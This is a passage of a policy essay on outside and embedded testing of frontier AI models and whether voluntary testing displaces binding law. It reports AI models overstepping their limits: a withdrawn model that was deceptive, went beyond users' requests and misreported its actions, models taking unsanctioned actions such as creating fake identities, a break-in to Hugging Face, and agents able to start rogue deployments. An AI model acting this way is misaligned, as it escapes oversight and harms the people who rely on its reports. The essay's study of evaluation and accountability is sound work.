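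The developers' own tests have had clearer effects. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming Astra model had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) traced this judgement to internal evaluations. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It launched the model as GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, first to a limited set of organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

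Outsiders may have influenced that decision indirectly. Around that time, the UK institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) listed this among the results forcing developers to rethink some of their safety assumptions. But most of the actions were by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two were by GPT-5.6 Sol, so none involved Astra.

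OpenAI had also paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, and it held back some larger runs for future versions for longer. It restarted one large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. The break-in changed the training schedule more visibly than any published outside test has.

### The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra

Four weeks after that restart, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports the explanation given by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without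 checking back. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done.

This case is the best public evidence that a test result can stop a frontier release, even when the developer has already set a launch month. It counts against the view that developers release every model whatever the tests show. But CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the concerns to researchers during internal testing, and none of these reports credits an outside tester. Citing the case as proof that outside testing works would itself create some false legitimacy.

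It matters who ran the tests because OpenAI chose them, set the passing standard and decided what would happen to a model that fell short. It could lower that standard for the next model, perhaps under pressure from a competitor's launch, and outsiders might not notice. An outside tester's finding is more useful because the developer can't revise it, but only if the developer has to take it into account.

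OpenAI has now held back a model that failed its own tests, so when it releases a later model without publishing results, the release is some evidence that the model did acceptably on those tests. Readers know of no model held back over an outside tester's findings, so when a system card names an outside tester but gives no results, the release is little evidence that the tester found nothing serious.

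Critics shouldn't make too much of the missing precedent, however, because outside testers usually see a model late, after the developer has run its own tests and decided that the model is probably fit to release. Models with obvious problems may never reach them. Suppose, using the invented numbers from the earlier example, that a developer runs the deep test on 1,000 models and withdraws the 80 dangerous ones it catches. Outside testers then run the short test on the remaining 920, of which 20 are dangerous. They catch 6, assuming that what they miss is unrelated to what the developer missed. Even if the developer withdrew all 6, its own tests would account for 80 of the 86 withdrawals.

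Only one such withdrawal is on the public record, so it's not surprising that an outside tester didn't cause it. The 6 models would still be well worth catching, because the developer was about to release them.

Outsiders also do less of the testing than developers do. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside testers work with several developers, and some receive funding from developers they help evaluate. Even if developers took every result equally seriously, most of the results that could delay a release would be their own.

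A better test of the premise would be a case where an outsider reported a serious hazard just before launch and the developer had to choose between acting on the finding and keeping the launch date. GPT-5.5 is the closest case, because OpenAI released it before the UK institute could confirm that the repaired safeguards worked. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that companies document such corrections and that the outside organisation then retest them, but OpenAI was not required to follow that process.

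## What testers may publish and what their silence means

The public knows about the unconfirmed repair to GPT-5.5's safeguards because OpenAI disclosed it in the system card. If OpenAI had left it out, readers would have depended on the institute to report it, as far as its agreement with OpenAI allowed. Such agreements also determine who has final approval of a tester's text and whether the tester may say that something was left out.

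The terms of publication determine how much a reader can infer from a tester's report or from the lack of one. When a tester may publish whatever it finds, a clean report is evidence that it found nothing serious, and silence after a test is unusual enough to raise questions. When the developer can stop publication, the public sees only the reports the developer allowed. A long run of clean reports may then mean either that the models were safe or that the developer blocked the bad reports.

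In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues list what the public might get after an assessment: nothing, a statement that it took place, a summary or a detailed report. A bare statement gives readers little more than the tester's name.

### From confidential pilots to company approval

The 2023 pilots were almost entirely closed. METR later described them as "all under NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). If ARC Evals had found something alarming that OpenAI or Anthropic wanted to keep private, it could not have told the public, so its silence was almost no evidence about the safety of GPT-4 or Claude 2.

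By 2025 METR was publishing detailed reports, though companies had to approve some of them first. METR's Lucas Sato later listed what was missing from its report on GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato added that none of this had affected METR's conclusions. Readers can't check that, but they know what kind of material is missing.

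METR also began to review Anthropic's risk reports on its own models. For the first review, in October 2025, Anthropic shared internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. METR (2025) tried to mark each place where its conclusions drew on this non-public evidence. In March 2026, Anthropic gave METR the full text of its report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) addressed the redactions in the public version. Unlike outside readers, a tester with the full text can judge whether the redacted passages matter.

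Anthropic still had a veto over some of this work in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have blocked their review or redacted any part of it. It did neither. METR made small changes to the wording and method after hearing from Anthropic, but kept its conclusions.

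That is reassuring about this review but is weak evidence of how Anthropic uses vetoes in general, because a notice that a company did not use its veto can appear only in a review the company allowed. METR's staff also knew about the veto while they were writing, and that probably influenced their choice of words at least once.

Outsiders can't solve this by comparing the number of tests started with the number of reports published. METR (2026) has six levels of confidentiality and puts unreleased models at the most restricted end. Only the researchers directly involved are allowed to know what such a model can do, when it is tested or even which developer built it, and they refer to it by a codename.

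Developers have good reasons for the secrecy. They lend testers things that competitors and criminals would like to have, and METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes neither incident exposed anything sensitive, but a developer could still reasonably ask for strict rules.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR worked under much looser terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The report examined whether the AI agents these companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. METR assessed the companies rather than a particular model, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a release was imminent.

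Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. The company also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast the technology was progressing. METR then wrote a private report for each company, followed by a public report that included only the non-public facts the companies had approved for disclosure.

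A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft, stating explicitly that it was giving notice and not asking for approval. It still made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against attempts to detect and stop them.

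No company could veto the text of the report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and its explanation of why is more useful than most outside criticism of the report.

Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that this judgment was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note in the text.

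METR's need for good relations with the companies also influenced other choices. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it objected to redactions only when it had relatively strong grounds. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that was not particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried to avoid encouraging comparisons between the companies.

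The omission of some unflattering claims is probably less serious than it sounds. METR says claims were dropped only if they were both shaky and marginal, and a careful, independent editor might have dropped them too. The lack of comparisons between companies is a bigger loss. A bank choosing between two developers would want to know which is more careful, and a finding about four companies together puts little pressure on any one of them.

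One reader replied to METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This seems right about the balance of power, and METR more or less conceded it. But the imbalance doesn't prove that the report was a whitewash. METR stood by its conclusions, which were uncomfortable for all four participants, and expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

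### An invented example of silent withdrawal

The silent exit is harder to evaluate because outsiders can't tell whether a company used it. Perhaps only four companies joined the pilot and all of them stayed, or perhaps a fifth left halfway through. An example with invented numbers shows how such a term affects the public record over time.

Suppose testers carry out 100 assessments, and 10 of them concern dangerous models. The testers detect the danger in 6 of the 10 and never raise a false alarm. All 6 developers then withdraw silently. The public sees 94 clean reports, 4 of which are wrong, and no adverse reports.

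A clean report is just as informative as it would be under full publication. With or without the silent exit, 94 models get a clean report and 4 of those are dangerous, so a model with a clean report has a 4.3% chance of being dangerous, down from 10% before testing. A hospital assessing one particular model loses no information, provided it knows how common dangerous models are and how good the testers are.

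The spotless record becomes worthless. Suppose far more of the 100 models are dangerous, say 40. The testers detect the same share as before, so they catch 24, and those 24 developers withdraw.

| | Clean reports | Clean reports that are wrong | Adverse reports the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dangerous models, everything published | 94 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 dangerous models, silent withdrawal | 94 | 4 | 0 |
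| 40 dangerous models, everything published | 76 | 16 | 24 |
| 40 dangerous models, silent withdrawal | 76 | 16 | 0 |

With silent withdrawal, the public sees only clean reports in both cases, even though a clean report is wrong about five times as often when 40 models are dangerous (21% against 4.3%). If every report were published, the 24 adverse ones would show readers that dangerous models had become common and that they should trust clean reports less. Silent withdrawal hides this evidence, so in either case someone could argue that testers have examined dozens of models and never found a serious problem.

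A reader can learn little from the absence of a report, because many developers never invite a tester. In the first case, all 6 of the withdrawn models are dangerous, so a reader who could identify them would have a reliable warning. But suppose there are also 200 models that no outsider assessed, and 10% of those are dangerous. Then 26 of the 206 models without a report are dangerous, or 12.6%, which is barely above the 10% that a reader would have assumed anyway.

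The obvious remedy is to let testers announce when a company withdraws. An announcement would prompt questions, though it wouldn't prove anything, because some companies would leave for innocent reasons, such as a shortage of staff to support the work. But developers might refuse to join under that rule. If they will take part only when they can leave silently, allowing silent exits gives the public 94 useful reports that it would otherwise not have. The public should still ignore any claim about the record as a whole.

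In the pilot, unlike in the example, METR published an adverse conclusion about the industry, so the terms did not filter out all bad news. They were better suited to filtering out bad news about one company.

### The terms of autumn 2026

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It wrote that it wanted "to be publicly accountable for the decisions we're making" but couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Testers would therefore see the information on the public's behalf and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people from METR work in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and internal tools.

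Anthropic gave up its veto over what this team writes, a point Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But the company kept the right to redact, and used it heavily in the first assessment.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted the text and whether METR's findings depended on the missing parts. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't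 discuss.

This right to disclose redactions is the main improvement over the earlier terms. A reader of the November assessment knows that evidence is missing, roughly what it concerns and that METR relied on it. If a later report under the same terms has no such notice, the reader can infer that nothing important is missing. Under the rule METR had agreed to for the May report, quite a lot could be removed without a note.

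Readers who know that evidence is missing still can't evaluate it. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain. Outside experts might draw a different conclusion from the same evidence, but they can't currently see it.

The deeper access let METR compare the public claims in Anthropic's risk report with a private version of the report, which testing through an API would not have allowed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

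*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions differ. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

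Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was about it. Outsiders could learn this only from someone who had read the private report and was free to talk about it.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside them). In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI promises these testers "access to some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with staff. Each tester gets only the access that OpenAI agrees its task requires.

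| Assessment | Length | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | risks from building and using Anthropic's models | no veto; Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | four months | whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | OpenAI can redact confidential information; special rules for what employees say |
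| METR at OpenAI | a first phase that covers one training run | misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | six weeks | how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | continuing collaboration | the inner workings of models in training | OpenAI can redact confidential information; mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers |

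(Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success.)

The scope is narrower at OpenAI, but within the selected training run, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments. Apollo Research has a team of six and will publish two reports that include the questions it could not assess.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one of these agreements. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals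 affected its conclusions. This disclosure works like METR's right to mention redactions, because a company that refuses a reasonable request must expect people to read about it.

Transluce's staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but the agreement forbids it to publish results about that model. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the internal model turned out to be far more deceptive than the released ones, Transluce could tell the committee but not the public. This is a serious gap because a good part of the case for embedded assessment is that models can cause harm before release.

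OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before testers publish them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, lists this among the principles the company set out in September. Security researchers commonly accept such delays because attackers can exploit a published flaw until someone repairs it. That reason is weaker for findings about a model's character, which attackers can't exploit in the same way. A delay can also extend past the model's launch, so that customers adopt it before they can read what the tester found.

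Both companies entered these arrangements voluntarily and can choose to leave them. OpenAI wouldn't need to expel a tester whose report it disliked, because most of its pilots end on their own. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six weeks with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but they haven't finalised the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while still hoping for better access from the company it is writing about, a pressure that no contract clause can entirely remove.

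### What employees may tell testers

Employees can often point testers to problems they wouldn't have thought to look for. But NPR reported that Apollo Research can talk freely only with OpenAI employees whom the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee who has a concern and doesn't want a manager to know about it therefore has little reason to get in touch.

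Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, also restrict publishing what OpenAI employees say. Apollo may publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from published gossip, and a single employee may well be mistaken. But it also means that OpenAI can keep a true statement out of a report by declining to confirm it, though Apollo can then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

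These rules came soon after a dispute about this kind of contact. In early October 2026, NPR reported that OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety. The dismissals followed accusations that researchers had shared information with METR. Dealing with METR had been part of the job for one of the three, Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and the other outside organisation that investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

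The case for OpenAI is that a developer that opens its systems to outsiders needs to protect confidential information. It can't control what they see if individual employees decide for themselves what to pass on. Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, wrote that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". The company also told NPR that testers have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally.

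The dismissed employees later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded testers. When the company announced its terms in November, Korbak wrote that such auditing can work only if the testers have the same access as employees and are not simply "hired to do a specific job". Korbak saw Sam Altman's September promise as an awkward overpromise that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly.

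An accusation of sharing information doesn't establish what anyone shared, or whether OpenAI had cleared it for METR to see. The company could have been entitled to dismiss all three employees and still have been backing away from its promise. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees who are unsure whether a fact is cleared for METR will now probably keep quiet, and testers who rely on staff to point out their blind spots will hear less.

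### Whether deeper access answers the worry

Supporters of embedded assessment see it as the solution to short tests on checkpoints lent by the developer, but critics fear it could make false legitimacy worse. A tester based in the developer's offices sounds much more like an inspector than one with API access, so people may trust it much more, even if it still works there only as long as the developer allows it.

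Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it isn't meaningfully independent of Anthropic, doesn't have enough staff, and has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". The essay came out days after Amodei's pledge and a month before the terms, so it is more about the idea than the details.

METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges credits METR for its candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem for its independence. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges suggests that METR would probably have to recuse itself by that standard.

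The comparison with accountants is only partly fair, because accountancy has many thousands of qualified people. Very few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them have worked together. A rule that excluded everyone with friends at a developer might leave testers who are independent but not very good. Anthropic says it looks for both expertise and independence, and the two probably conflict at the moment.

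METR can cite its funding and its record as evidence of its independence. It takes no money from frontier developers, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It has also publicly contradicted companies it works with. It reported that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold and that the company's public wording was less informative than it could have been. A tester too close to Anthropic to criticise it would be unlikely to publish either finding.

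Financial independence is weaker elsewhere in the new arrangements. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed testers. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Anthropic acknowledged when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work for the company, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it believed it could be worth more on its own, so the report doesn't show that OpenAI controls it.

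The criticism about staffing has better support in the record. In the first embedded assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks on part of Anthropic's monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face break-in. The testers couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Six people at Anthropic is a big improvement on one, but it is still a small team to follow a company whose research is speeding up, and new funding takes time to turn into trained staff.

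Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer. Amodei defended embedded testers by comparing them with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisors when it dislikes their conclusions, because they are there by law. Gyges finds the comparison so misleading that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight. Anthropic's later decision to give up its veto is some evidence against that motive, but the essay's argument doesn't depend on the motive, because the difference in legal power is real either way.

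Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute GovAI, largely accept that the pilots were too limited, and propose a better design. They want assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Testers would get the same access as employees in similar roles, and the developer would have to give a reason for any refusal. The developer could redact information that met a narrow definition of "sensitive", but never because a finding was unfavourable. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and the developer would publish which recommendations it meant to adopt. Serious concerns would go to the board, and then to a government body if the company failed to deal with them.

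Quarterly publication would make silence easier to notice, because everyone would know when a report was due. This is much harder to achieve with one-off assessments that testers may not even mention. The proposal doesn't fully meet Gyges's objection, though, since a developer could still cancel the arrangement unless something outside it, such as a law, prevented that. The government body in the last step would also need the power to act.

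Mowshowitz takes a position between Gyges and the companies. He thinks people should be happy that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible testers and valuable subjects, but he insists that the result isn't what Altman promised. Transluce agrees on the facts, describing its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which he finds plausible, and didn't mention Altman's much stronger pledge. He hopes the pilots will lead OpenAI to fulfil that pledge too. OpenAI says it expects these relationships to deepen, which is compatible with his hope but commits the company to very little.

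If testers can't have legal authority for now, the best substitute may be to let outsiders check their work. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes this case in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" developers' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to verify and the science of losing control of AI is still very young. She thinks outside investigators should behave like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other developers could then copy what works, researchers with nothing to gain from faster AI could join the debate, and readers could tell a competent and demanding tester from an overly friendly one.

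On this view, readers have to trust that METR isn't lying, but they shouldn't have to trust its judgement. Cotra believes METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in came fairly close to this standard, although METR didn't share its prompts or code. Six weeks after her essay, METR published the assessment of Anthropic from which the company had removed most of the best evidence. Readers of that assessment had to trust METR's judgement, so they also had to consider its friendships, funding and hopes of being invited back.

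The missing evidence mattered less in November than it might have, because METR's conclusions were partly unwelcome to Anthropic. A tester that wanted to please its host would not have chosen them, so they are fairly credible even without the evidence. If a wholly reassuring report had the same share of its evidence removed, an outside reader could not tell whether METR had found good reasons for reassurance or had given Anthropic the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous material.

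## Whether voluntary testing makes binding rules less likely

METR can't publish evidence that Anthropic has redacted, and its staff can stay in Anthropic's offices only as long as the company allows it. A law could change both of these conditions. The critics' fourth premise is that voluntary testing makes such a law less likely to pass, or weaker if it does.

Voluntary testing could make binding rules less likely in three ways. Voters and lawmakers may feel that somebody is already dealing with the problem. People who want safer AI may put their money and careers into testing instead of campaigning for a law. And testing may shift the burden of proof, so that critics have to show that a model is dangerous, when developers might otherwise have had to show that it is safe.

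Voluntary testing has to lower the chance of a binding law by a fairly large amount to outweigh the good that the tests do. In the earlier invented example, 100 dangerous models are released with no tests, 70 with short voluntary ones and 20 under a law that requires deep ones. Suppose that law would have a 50% chance of passing if nobody tested voluntarily. Then the short tests do more harm than good only if they reduce that chance to below 20%. If the chance would have been 80%, they do more harm than good if they reduce it to below 68%. Displacement is therefore a greater concern when a strong law is already likely to pass.

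### Doing just enough

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), an economics paper that predates frontier model testing, starts from the fact that political action takes time and money. If companies voluntarily do part of what a law would require, people may decide that the law is no longer worth campaigning for.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a law would be worth 100 to the public and a campaign certain to win it would cost 30. If companies do nothing, people campaign and end up 70 better off. If companies voluntarily take measures worth 71, the law would add only 29, which is less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. Companies can do less to prevent a campaign that might fail. If it has an even chance of success, measures worth just over 40 are enough. In general, the measures must be worth just over L − c/p, where L is the value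 of the law, c is the cost of the campaign and p is its chance of success.

Maxwell and colleagues found support for this logic in data on toxic chemicals. Firms released less of these chemicals when the threat of regulation grew, which the researchers measured by membership in conservation groups. The threat of a law can thus produce some of the law's benefits even if the law never passes.

The public doesn't lose from this in the example, since it gets 71 without a campaign instead of 70 after one. Lyon argued similarly in the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003) that industry self-regulation was unlikely to harm the public, because activists who found it inadequate could still use the resources they had saved to press for a law.

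But the bargain is harmless only if people know roughly what the voluntary measures are worth. If false legitimacy leads people to believe that measures worth 20 are worth 71, nobody campaigns for binding rules and the public is 50 worse off than it would have been.

Later work identifies delay as a drawback of self-regulation, even when no one makes a mistake. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a contest over time between a company, activists and a regulator. When the regulator is active, the company regulates itself to pre-empt public rules, while activists boycott it to make those rules more likely. In the model, self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. A two-year delay probably matters more for frontier AI than for most industries, because several generations of models can come out in that time.

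Governments run some of the most important AI tests themselves, and their voluntary programmes may work differently from an industry's own. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that government programmes may be weak tools that officials use when political opposition has made stronger ones impossible. In early 1993, for example, the Clinton administration proposed several energy taxes, but it met fierce resistance and gave up by June. Later that year it presented a climate plan made up of subsidies and voluntary programmes.

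On this account, governments turn to voluntary programmes when a law is already blocked, so the programmes are not what blocks it. The White House's voluntary review of AI models in 2026 fits this account fairly well, since the administration already preferred that the industry police itself. Without the review, a law would still have been unlikely.

However, Lyon also warned that companies have more reason to fight a bill if they expect the government to offer them a friendly programme once the bill has failed.

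It also matters whether companies act together. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people, American chemical companies learned from a survey that the public trusted them about as little as it trusted tobacco companies. Their trade association created Responsible Care, a safety programme that all its members had to join. One of the programme's main goals was to prevent what the industry saw as excessive government intervention, and a past president of the association called the programme "the industry's franchise to operate".

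DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, led to stricter binding rules. In 1988 the company, acting alone, volunteered to end production by 1999, which signalled to governments that the industry could manage without CFCs at a reasonable cost. By June 1990 governments had tightened the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone, from a 50% cut in production to a complete phase-out. DuPont gained more than any other company from the stricter rule because it led the market in substitutes.

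A single developer that invites testers into its offices is in a position like DuPont's, because it shows that deep access is feasible and would gain if a law made its competitors provide the same access. Six developers that sign a joint accord look more like the chemical industry.

### Experiments on support for laws

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether voluntary measures by companies reduce public support for binding rules. The researchers asked Americans about six environmental rules, including a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink and a requirement that new cars get at least 60 miles per gallon. People first gave their opinion of a rule with no mention of voluntary action. They were then told to suppose that companies had taken some voluntary step, and were asked about the rule again.

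The researchers varied how many companies took part (all or half) and how much they did. For plastic packaging, a deep measure meant containers with at least 70% recycled content, and a shallow one meant 30%.

The researchers surveyed 1,708 members of the public, two groups of activists, and two samples of government officials, of 923 and 608 people. One activist group was connected to the Audubon Society, which works to protect birds, and the other had signed a climate petition. The table shows how far support for the rules fell, on a 100-point scale, after people read the first voluntary measure on each issue.

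| Group | All companies, deep | All companies, shallow | Half the companies, deep | Half the companies, shallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates (2,374) | −20 | −15 | −6 | −4 |
| Petition signers (1,722) | −20 | −12 | −3 | −1 |
| Officials, first sample (923) | −12 | −8 | −2 | −1 |

The number of companies taking part mattered much more than what they did. A weak step by the whole industry reduced activists' support for a rule at least twice as much as a strong step by half of it. Activists distinguished between strong and weak steps when every company took part, but the public didn't.

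In the second sample of officials, support for the rules fell by 14 points when all companies took part, by 8 when 95% did, and by 4 when either 75% or 50% did. A few holdouts are apparently enough to preserve some of the support for a law that full participation would remove.

Malhotra (2019) also describes simulations based on these results. Supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when all companies adopted a shallow measure, and 4% when all adopted a deep one. If these percentages were a law's chances of passing, the fall to 16% would easily be enough for voluntary testing to do net harm in the example above, where the threshold is 49%. But whether a real law passes also depends on lobbying, timing and who holds power, so the simulated fall is closer to an upper limit on what reassurance alone could do.

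For most of the period since 2023, outside testing of frontier models was the kind of voluntary measure that had little effect in these experiments. Some developers took part and others didn't, and a developer might invite a tester for one model but not the next. The White House accord of September 2026 is closer to the kind that had a larger effect, because its six signatories have jointly promised to hire auditors. The critics' fear that voluntary testing will displace binding rules is therefore better founded for the accord than for the earlier tests. But all six signatories are American, and a lawmaker who wants a binding rule can still point to the companies that haven't signed.

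Malhotra concluded that greenwashing by a whole industry may work, and suggested that it may be more important for third parties to audit companies and tell the public what the companies are doing. This remedy is harder to apply to AI because the third-party audit is itself the voluntary measure, and the public may misjudge how thorough it is.

These results may not apply to AI testing. The participants had to take the companies' promises as given, whereas people who read about AI testing often read about its weaknesses in the same article. Only 9% of the officials invited to the first study completed it, and about three-quarters of those worked in local government. Officials answering a survey about tuna also did not face lobbyists, as they might when considering a real regulation.

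### Which laws lose support

Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on how credible the voluntary measure is. For *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2020) surveyed 1,564 people in Switzerland around a national referendum on how Swiss firms should behave in other countries. About 60% supported state intervention at the outset. Corporate self-regulation reduced that support, but only credible initiatives reduced it substantially.

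Improving voluntary testing may also weaken support for a law. A respected tester with deep access makes a developer's promises more credible, so it may reduce that support more than an obscure tester would. If the testing is good, the public at least benefits from it. The worst case is a superficial test that people assume is thorough because of the tester's reputation.

Voluntary action can also increase support for a law. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, ran two studies of how people react when companies announce practices such as selling only cage-free eggs. They found that these announcements can raise public support for laws making the practice compulsory, though the effect varies with people's political orientation. One explanation they consider is that a company's decision leads people to see that the issue needs regulation.

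The apparent conflict between the two American papers may come from the different laws they covered. In most of the questions from Malhotra and colleagues, the law went well beyond the voluntary measure. For example, companies recycled more plastic, and the law would have banned plastic packaging altogether. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require everyone to do what some companies had already chosen to do. The studies also differ in other ways, so the choice of laws may not fully explain the conflict, but it would make sense for a voluntary practice to help a law that copies it and hurt one that goes much further.

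If that's right, voluntary testing could make a law requiring outside tests more likely and a ban on dangerous models less likely. People may then disagree about whether voluntary testing displaces binding rules because they want different laws. ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), would have more reason to worry about voluntary testing than a group that wants mandatory audits.

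Polls on AI show little sign that voluntary measures have satisfied the American public. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, voters preferred required review of AI to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. According to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 80% of adults would let the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. Asked about the rules that AI companies have proposed for their own industry, 43% said these were designed primarily to benefit the companies, and 9% said primarily to protect the public.

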